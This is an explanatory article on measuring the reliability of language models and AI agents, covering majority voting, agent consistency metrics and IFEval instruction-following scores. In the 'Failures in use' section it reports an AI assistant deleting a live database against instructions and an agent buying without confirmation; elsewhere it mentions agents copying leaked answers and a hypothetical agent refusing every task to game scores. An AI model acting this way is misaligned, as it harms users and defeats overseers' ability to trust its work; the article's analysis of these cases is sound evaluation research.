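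Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. These drops are harder to interpret. The correct answers were evenly spread to begin with, so avoiding D should lower a model's accuracy about as much before the shuffle as after it. With only 48 questions, chance may account for part of the fall.

Training can also concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding suggests this happens when companies train models on human feedback, and notes that OpenAI reported worse calibration in GPT-4 after such training. The audit did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback.

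### When different models agree

Repeated agreement was also an unreliable sign of correctness in a second company's models. In an exploratory check, Ding put 48 of the GPQA questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models, ten times each. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most consistent of the three but slightly less accurate than Sonnet (58% compared with 63%). That difference is only about two questions, so the check is weak evidence that the most advanced models are the most overconfident. Ding also couldn't control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning.

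The Claude models often made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 got 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when about five matches would be expected from how often each model chose each letter. Haiku's results were similar. Opus chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could more easily be chance.

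*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with more models. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Using it alone would also have been cheaper than the vote, but a team needs an answer key to find out which model is best.

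### Newer models that reason

Ding's data are limited because the runners wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record exact model versions or run dates. Ding later repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions, using known versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, at the same accuracy of 48%, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement predicted correctness less well.

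The models are also old. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on only 17% of the AIME sets. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 recent contest questions, some from AIME 2026, to three open models that reason at length before answering. Their majority answers were right 78.4% of the time, although the largest model has only about 30 billion parameters.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of such reasoning by using two sizes of the open model Qwen3, in which users can turn it on or off. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six answers are wrong, four of them 12 and two of them 15, then seven of the 15 possible pairs match, a chance of 0.47. If the six were split evenly among three different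 answers, only three pairs would match, a chance of 0.20.

Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions). On the MATH-500 problems, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The remaining errors were therefore harder to detect from disagreement, but there were far fewer of them. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

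Agreement still predicted correctness well overall. With reasoning on, its AUROC for the two models was 0.92 and 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four sets. The figures were slightly higher with reasoning off. The choice of questions may partly explain why these results are much more encouraging than Ding's. Agreement distinguishes correct from incorrect answers more easily on a set that mixes easy and hard problems than on one where the model finds every problem hard.

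Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any confidence score can predict correct answers, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. On GPQA, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Althoubi estimates that about half of the model's correct answers were guesses, and that no score based on its outputs could have had an AUROC above 0.735.

When a vote is wrong, sampling the same model again rarely helps. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. They then drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the original answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one. When they required seven of the eight to agree, they never replaced an answer.

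Running programs that the model wrote to solve the problem worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree on a different answer to overturn the vote, the method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Agreement seems to be more informative when the answers come from a different method, although Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the code caused the improvement.

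### Where a wrong consensus comes from

Voting does harm when the most common answer is wrong, which is called a wrong consensus. If 30% of a model's samples are right and the other 70% agree on an error, a single sample will sometimes be correct, but the vote never will. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA and, according to Althoubi, found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one and 66% for the other. Even in the group of questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the Qwen model and 28.6% for the Llama model, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

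Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated how much agreement on wrong answers comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer to each question. They estimated this preference from some runs of a question (each run is one set of samples), simulated independent samples with the same preference, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in a held-out run.

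For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on both GPQA and AIME. A model that tends to give a wrong answer to a question will keep giving it. Further samples show more precisely how often it gives that answer, but they add no evidence about whether the answer is right.

On Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59–78% on AIME. Differences between the runners' prompts could explain the shortfall. If three prompts each steer the model to a different wrong answer, the answers within each run agree strongly, but combining any two runs makes the model appear split between two answers. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the gap on AIME. They could not tell whether the prompts, the models or something else caused the variation.

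*Simple Metrics of Consistency, Adherence and Verbosity as Signals of Language Model Reliability* also compares pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same question. The most common answer changed between runs on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a GPQA run agreed, the most common answer changed 17% of the time. An answer that nearly all samples give under one prompt may therefore not be the most common answer under another, so a team that can draw 50 samples would probably learn more from ten samples of each of five wordings than from 50 samples of one.

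### When a model approves its own work

Many AI agents check their own work, which relies on another kind of agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) calls it generator-evaluator self-consistency, and tests it by asking a model to produce something that meets a condition, then asking the same model whether it does. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with several listed attributes, and later denied that it had them all.

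Mancoridis and Hitzig ran such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no test, 80% agreement becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

They then compared each model's agreement with itself on medical concepts with how often it repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they accounted for scores on a medical exam, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. A self-consistency score 0.1 higher went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, however, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

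The result therefore rests on differences among ten models, which could have many causes. One possible cause is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown. These models would score well on many of the agreement tests and also let incomplete medical advice through. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of concepts. The link also became much weaker when they left out a test of whether models endorse answers with incomplete reasoning. Their study is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as an independent check, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

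### Saving computation and choosing cases for review

Agreement can save computation even when it predicts correctness poorly. If the first ten samples all give the answer B, another 40 are unlikely to change the vote, whether or not B is right. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. It needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, it used 82% fewer samples.

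Low agreement also helps a team decide which answers a person should check. In all four rows of the GPQA table, the majority answer was wrong more than 60% of the time when agreement was below 80%. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, a person who reviewed every set below 80% agreement would check 41% of all sets and catch about 61% of the wrong answers. A random selection of the same size would catch 41%. For GPT-4.1, the same rule would select 23% of the sets and catch about 29% of the wrong answers, which is only slightly better than chance. A team should measure how many errors the rule catches on its own model and questions before relying on it.

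The value of selecting low-agreement questions also depends on what is done with them. Ding simulated a system that passed these questions from cheaper models to more expensive ones. At best, its majority answers were right 36% of the time across both tests, compared with 34% when the system passed on questions at random and 40% when mini answered every question. The system sent difficult questions to GPT-4.1, which was no better at answering them.

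## Measuring whether AI agents succeed every time

An AI agent can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, looks up bookings, changes them and issues refunds, and a mistake at any step can leave the customer on the wrong flight. Researchers usually grade each attempt as a success or a failure, sometimes by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. They then repeat the task to see how often the agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used repeated attempts to compare agents built on 15 models.

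### One success or every success

Programmers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense when automatic tests can pick out a working program. An agent serving an airline customer gets only one attempt, and the next customer with the same request should get the same result. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

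Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in 80% of independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, and its chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Researchers calculate pass@5 and pass^5 for each task and then average over the tasks, so the results depend on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest also has 80% accuracy, but both its pass@5 and pass^5 are 0.80.

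A reliable estimate of pass^k requires more than k runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates it on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test that ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. If 16 of a task's 20 runs succeed, the simple estimate of pass^5 is 0.33 and the unbiased one is 4,368/15,504, or 0.28. With only five runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 for a task can only be 0 or 1.

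*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the plain success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.512/0.8 = 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks scores 1. Tasks that an agent always fails add nothing to either number, so this ratio, unlike the Princeton formula, gives no credit for failing consistently.

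### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested agents that used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in May 2026. Each agent attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

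The protocol was to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also reworded the tasks, made some software tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The last column of the table is calculated using their formulas for the overall score.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Share of overall score |
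|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs all succeed or all fail | 1/9 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action | 1/18 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order | 1/18 |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and time are | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1/9 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 1/9 |
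| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when requests are reworded | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | 0 |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of confidence for telling successes from failures | 0 |
| | Brier score | Closeness of each confidence rating to the result | 1/3 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0 |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0 |

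### What the outcome-consistency formula rewards

The outcome score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which comes from the variance of the result. Because the result can only be 1 or 0, its variance is p(1 − p), which reaches a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

The score also rescales the chance that two runs match, meaning that both succeed or both fail. With a success rate of p, that chance is p² + (1 − p)², and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)² again. Two runs match 68% of the time whether the success rate is 80% or 20%, so both rates score 0.36.

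The formula ignores how an agent fails. Five different wrong answers count as the same outcome, although their answer agreement would be low.

With few runs, the estimated score is too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. Two or three successes give 0.04, one or four give 0.36, and none or five give 1. Weighting these scores by their probabilities gives an average of 0.625 × 0.04 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.2. In general, if the true score is S, the average estimate from K independent runs is S + (1 − S)/K. With five runs, a true score of 0.36 therefore gives an average estimate of about 0.49.

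This inflation does not change the expected order of the agents if they all have the same number of runs, but some seem to have had fewer. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives an accuracy of 20.5% on the 26 airline tasks, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page gives 79.5%. Five runs per task would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to either figure. Three runs per task would make 78 attempts, and 16 and 62 successes would match the two figures. Three runs also inflate the score more than five do. With three runs, an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.33.

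Assuming three runs, the published scores also show that an agent that usually fails can be almost as consistent as one that usually succeeds. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.76 means that it got the same result every time on 19 of the 26 tasks, and it must have failed at least 16 of those every time. GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 means that it got the same result every time on 21 tasks, and it always succeeded on 18 or 19 of those. GPT-5.5's pass^3 is therefore about 0.7, while Claude 3 Haiku's is at most 0.12.

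According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an error in the preprint's formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five received the same score as two out of five. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail. They chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they are less likely to have picked ones that would show slow progress.

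How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how one measures it. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a reliability of 0.85. The reliability scores are closer together partly because even weak agents do well on several of the metrics. Reliability still lags, but by less, if one compares how far the agents fall short of perfect scores. Between these two agents, the error rate falls from 83% to 20%, about a quarter of its original size, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, about half of its original size.

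Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation is that the formula guarantees a fairly high score to agents that rarely succeed. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 at an accuracy of 12.9% but 0 at 50%.

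Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent with that same 12.9% accuracy. Its outcome consistency is 0.84, the same as that of the three agents with the highest overall reliability, which are 68.5% to 79.2% accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low accuracy made some models more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks. They could test whether size itself reduces consistency by comparing small and large models with similar success rates.

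They also found that agents tend to choose the same types of action in each run but vary the order. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, then reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four actions, so the order scores 0.5.

But some of the gap between the two metrics comes from how they are calculated. If one run consists of four searches and another of three searches and a final read, the order score is 0.75 and the mix score is about 0.86, even though nothing has been reordered. The lower scores for order are therefore not purely a sign of unstable planning. In creative work, varied paths may even be an advantage, and Rabanser and colleagues say that users can leave these metrics out.

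### Better calibration without better warnings

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, did not improve as much. It generally rose on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and it fell in some of the newest models. A company could therefore estimate more accurately how many tasks an agent will fail, but might not be better able to tell which tasks to pass to a person.

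Rising accuracy could explain some of the improvement in calibration. If an agent reports 90% confidence in everything and its accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its confidence is no more informative than before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies' training methods have reduced overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.7's consistent underconfidence on GAIA gives this some support, but they found that all the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench.

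The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It squares the difference between each confidence rating and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages the squares and subtracts the average from 1. Take an agent that succeeds on seven tasks out of ten. If it reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.79. If it reports 95% for every success and 30% for every failure, its calibration drops to about 0.88, but its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.97. The second set of ratings is much more useful for deciding which results to check.

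### Tool failures and reworded requests

Most agents had nearly perfect scores for coping with tool failures and changed data formats. Their scores differed more when requests were reworded to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy after rewording.

The fault scores may be high because few faults reached the agents. The protocol selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, such as a timeout. But in the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself then tries to recover up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls would return an error to the agent. If the experiments followed this code, they are weak evidence that agents handle failing tools well.

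### Faulty answer keys

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the full set reports known problems with 24 of them, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. This is why the main study used only the other 26.

Accuracy rose when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks. The nine agents with the highest robustness scores had accuracies of 32% to 59% in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 45% to 83% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, though the top nine may not be the same agents in both.

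Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. A hypothetical case shows why. Suppose an agent handles all 50 tasks correctly in every run and reports 90% confidence, but errors in the answer key cause 24 of them to be marked wrong. Its measured accuracy is 52%, its calibration score falls from 0.90 to 0.62, and its Brier score falls from 0.99 to about 0.61. Its outcome consistency stays at 1 because the same 24 tasks are marked wrong in every run. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that the grading is correct.

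GAIA had two other problems that could raise outcome consistency. Before a later round of fixes, agents could find correct answers in a file stored alongside the task or on websites that had copied the test, and an agent that copies an answer will tend to succeed every time. A missing software component also kept agents from opening Excel spreadsheets, so they failed every task that included one, every time.

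### Averaging the metrics into one score

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability score is just the Brier score, which measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its actual success, while outcome consistency is only a third of the consistency score. The Brier score therefore counts three times as much as whether the agent succeeds or fails consistently. Rabanser and colleagues say other weights may suit other uses and recommend looking at the individual metrics.

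On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both have an overall reliability of 0.82, which is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The less accurate agent scores higher on consistency (0.80 against 0.76) and lower on predictability (0.72 against 0.78), and both score 0.94 on robustness. Moving enough weight from predictability to consistency would put the less accurate agent ahead. The researchers ask developers to report reliability alongside accuracy, and these two agents are a good reason to do so.

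They leave safety out of the average because rare disasters would barely affect it. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. But their separate safety score is also an average. It multiplies the share of tasks with violations by the severity of those violations and subtracts the result from 1, so the same agent would score 0.99. A company that wants to prevent disasters would have to look at the worst cases directly.

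Because of the exclusion, a reader of the overall score may also miss frequent violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the airline tasks, according to the AI judge that checked the transcripts, and still had an overall reliability of 0.70.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise an agent for these scores without fixing the causes of failure, creating a false sense of security. An agent that refused every task in the same way and reported zero confidence would have perfect outcome consistency and a perfect Brier score. Its robustness would be undefined, because the formula divides by its normal accuracy, which is zero. If the agent completed a few very easy tasks in every condition, its robustness could be perfect too.

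### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, proposed a similar average for language models that answer questions. Their Composite Reliability Score gives equal weight to three parts:

- Calibration is 1 minus the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy, divided by the largest gap among the models compared.
- Robustness is the share of accuracy that remains after typos, paraphrases and deliberately misleading word changes.
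- Uncertainty is the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1.

"Simple Metrics of Consistency, Adherence and Verbosity as Signals of Language Model Reliability" tested ten open models on five question sets. It rates models with a total score of at least 0.8 as highly reliable and suitable for deployment with minimal supervision, those between 0.6 and 0.8 as needing human oversight, and those below 0.6 as unsuitable where safety is critical.

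The calibration part depends on which other models are in the comparison. Falcon-7B scored 0 because it had the largest gap, although that gap was only 6.2 percentage points. Mistral-8x22B had a gap of 3.1 points, so by the formula it should score 0.50. Adding a model with a gap of 12.4 points would raise Mistral's score to 0.75 without any change in Mistral.

Several published scores also don't match the formulas. The three lowest totals are higher than the averages of their parts:

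| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty | Published total | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The total scores for LLaMA-3-7B and Falcon-7B can't be weighted averages of their three component scores, because each total is higher than all three. Mistral-7B's true average would move it from the middle tier to the lowest.

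Mistral-8x22B, the only model in the top tier, has a published calibration score of 0.91. But its calibration gap was 2.5 points even after the best statistical correction that Salla and colleagues tried, and the formula converts a gap of that size to a score of about 0.60. With that score, the model's total would be 0.70, and no model would qualify for minimal supervision.

Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and found that the top three and bottom three models stayed in the same order. This suggests that the ranking is fairly stable, but not that it is valid.

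### Failures in use

Neither team checked whether agents or models with higher scores failed less often in real use. Salla and colleagues set their deployment tiers without data on such failures. Rabanser and colleagues matched their metrics to three known incidents and concluded that testing could have revealed the weakness behind each one before release, but they did not run the tests on those systems.

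In one of the incidents, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. The overall score excludes harm severity and compliance, the metrics that would most directly have detected these failures.

The remaining case was a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that its outcome consistency would have been low because different users would have got different answers. But if it gave everyone the same bad advice, its outcome consistency would have been perfect.

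Incidents like these can help researchers choose what to measure, but they don't show how often a system fails. Pan and colleagues point out that calculating a failure rate also requires a record of how much people used the system, such as the number of tasks or tool calls. A proper test of either composite would score several systems before release and then compare their failures per thousand tasks. Until someone runs that test, Salla and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 is only a convention.

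### Whether capable agents would be reliable anyway

Developers can't tell from an agent's accuracy whether its failures are predictable enough to study and guard against, so reliability is worth measuring separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed, since it would be perfectly consistent and could report total confidence in everything. But they argue in their appendix that current agents are far from that point and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

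Their outcome-consistency formula supports the reply at current levels of accuracy. At 80% accuracy, average outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone leaves consistency largely unknown. But at 99% it can't be lower than 0.96, so for this metric the objection becomes largely correct well before agents are perfect. Accuracy on one set of tasks still wouldn't show how an agent handles reworded requests or how much damage its remaining failures do.

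In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences. They think studying reliability separately would stop mattering for these agents once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

They also acknowledged that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years, but they rejected that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. The most accurate agent in the final study failed 20% of the time, so it would have to cut its errors by a factor of 200 to succeed 99.9% of the time.

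## Instruction adherence checked by code

Adherence can be much easier to grade than an airline agent's work, because a few lines of code can check whether an answer has at least 400 words or contains a comma. Grading the agent requires a simulated airline and a correct final state for every booking. The best-known test of adherence by code is IFEval, from researchers at Google. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) limits the test to instructions that a program can verify. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone", because readers can disagree about whether an answer meets them.

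### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, in nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Use exactly 4 bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Avoid certain words |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with a given phrase |
| Combination | 2 | Give two different responses |
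| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to each basic task. They had a language model remove illogical combinations and reword the prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to get a good night's sleep. The dataset stores the relation "at least" and the number 400 with the prompt. The program counts the words in the answer and passes it if there are 400 or more. Because it checks only length, it would pass a 400-word answer that was off topic or just repeated the word "sleep", and it would fail an excellent post of 390 words.

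Some correct answers fail for trivial reasons. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate a loose score alongside the strict one. The program makes eight versions of each answer, using every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. The answer passes if any version does. The email then passes, but so do some answers that break the instruction. If the limit is fewer than 50 words, a 55-word answer passes once its opening line, "Sure, here is a short summary:", is removed.

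Because a prompt can contain several instructions, Zhou and colleagues report both the share of instructions followed (the instruction level) and the share of prompts on which every instruction is followed (the prompt level).

The two choices produce four scores. In 2023, GPT-4 got 76.9% on the harshest (strict, prompt level) and 85.4% on the most lenient (loose, instruction level). The version of *IFEval* in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government, reports the average of all four, which would be 81.3% for GPT-4. IFEval scores are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with its scoring rule.

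### Ten similar prompts instead of one

By 2025, GPT-5 passed 95.9% of IFEval's prompts under the strictest scoring rule. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores hold when the prompts change slightly. In a pilot experiment, they varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could pass many prompts with one limit and fail them with the next, for example when "at most 600" became "at most 610".

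They then built IFEval++, which adds nine "cousin" prompts to each of the 541 originals. The cousins of the blog-post prompt show the three kinds of change:

- Three cousins reword the request but keep the limit of at least 400 words.
- Three add another instruction, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The program doesn't grade the addition, which is there only as a distraction.
- Three change the requirement slightly, for example to "around 450 words", and the program's settings change to match.

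For each case, reliable@k is 1 if the model passes all k prompts and 0 otherwise. The reported score is the average over the 541 cases. The metric resembles pass^k but uses k different prompts instead of repeating one.

All 46 models did worse on reliable@10 than on IFEval. GPT-5, the best of them, fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. An old version of GPT-3.5 fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

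Random variation between runs explains only part of the drop. When Dong and colleagues sampled ten answers to each original IFEval prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten times on 85.6% of prompts. With ten different prompts, it passed all ten in 71.0% of cases. Some of the further drop is understandable, because "around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400 words".

Rankings also changed between the two metrics. Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10. Its relative drop of 27% was the second smallest among these models, so it seems steadier than most. However, the models' scores were close enough that small differences could move a model many places. Only 3.3 percentage points, or about 18 prompts, separated 17th place from 7th on IFEval, and the models from second to eighth place on reliable@10 were within 2.2 points of one another.

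### Flawed prompts

Some IFEval prompts were impossible to pass or had checks that didn't match them. One required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. Another called for the letter "o" at least six times, but its check required fewer than six. A third called for at least four "#" characters, but its check could count only letters. Dong and colleagues corrected such errors before running their tests.

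Dong and colleagues had a language model write the cousin prompts and GPT-5 mini screen them, with the checking code included in GPT-5 mini's instructions. In a trial on 3,000 deliberately broken prompts, the screening caught 99.9%. Accidental errors may be harder to spot, and any that remain have a larger effect on reliable@10, because one impossible prompt fails the whole case. If 1% of the cousin prompts were flawed, about 9% of cases would contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁹). Dong and colleagues correctly point out that GPT-5's score shows most cases are passable, but the score doesn't show how many of GPT-5's failures are due to faults in the test.

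### Why GPT-5's failures cluster

If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). It actually passed all ten in 78%, so only about 117 of the 541 cases contained at least one failure, instead of about 185. GPT-5's failures therefore fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

The 66% figure holds only if all cases are equally difficult. If GPT-5 instead always passed on 73% of the cases and passed 85% of the time on the others, its average would still be about 96%, but it would pass all ten prompts in 78% of cases (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85¹⁰). Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce the observed score.

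The calculation also assumes that the cousins are as easy as the originals. If they are harder on average, independent failures would leave fewer than 66% of cases with no failures, and the real failures are even more clustered than the comparison suggests.

Dong and colleagues' results confirm that difficulty varies a lot between types of instruction. The average pass rates below appear to cover all ten prompts in each case, and the last column raises each rate to the tenth power.

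| Instruction (GPT-5) | Average pass rate | Passed all ten | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only capital letters | 80.4% | 44.0% | 11% |
| JSON, a data format | 88.8% | 52.9% | 30% |
| Number of words | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Given closing phrase | 98.8% | 88.5% | 89% |
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.5% | 97.3% | 95% |

Failures also cluster within the first three types, so something besides the type of instruction also makes some cases hard. They don't seem to cluster for closing phrases. Judging from the percentages, each type appeared in only about 17 to 50 cases, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

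A team that learns its model handles text in capitals poorly can use ordinary software to convert the text instead. Clustered failures frustrate users more than scattered ones, because rewording a request that has just failed is less likely to help.

Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models to rate their confidence that they would follow a prompt. The ratings were barely better than guessing at predicting whether the models did, with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.518. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations reached about 0.76.

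Checking the answer and trying again if it fails works better. Qwen3-4B normally passed all ten prompts in 52.5% of cases. With three attempts per prompt and a program to pick out a passing answer, it did better than Llama 3.3 70B with one attempt. A product could use the same method wherever code can check an instruction, though the passing answer the program picks may not be the most useful one.

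### Whether a passing answer is a good answer

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ grades the content of answers. They defend this by arguing that a model must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt. Apart from errors in the test, a failed check is good evidence that something is wrong, but passing is weaker evidence of a good answer, especially when developers train models to pass.

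Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, first showed that models can score high on IFEval and still do poorly on other types of constraint. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as using two statements for every question. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types and had not learned to follow constraints in general.

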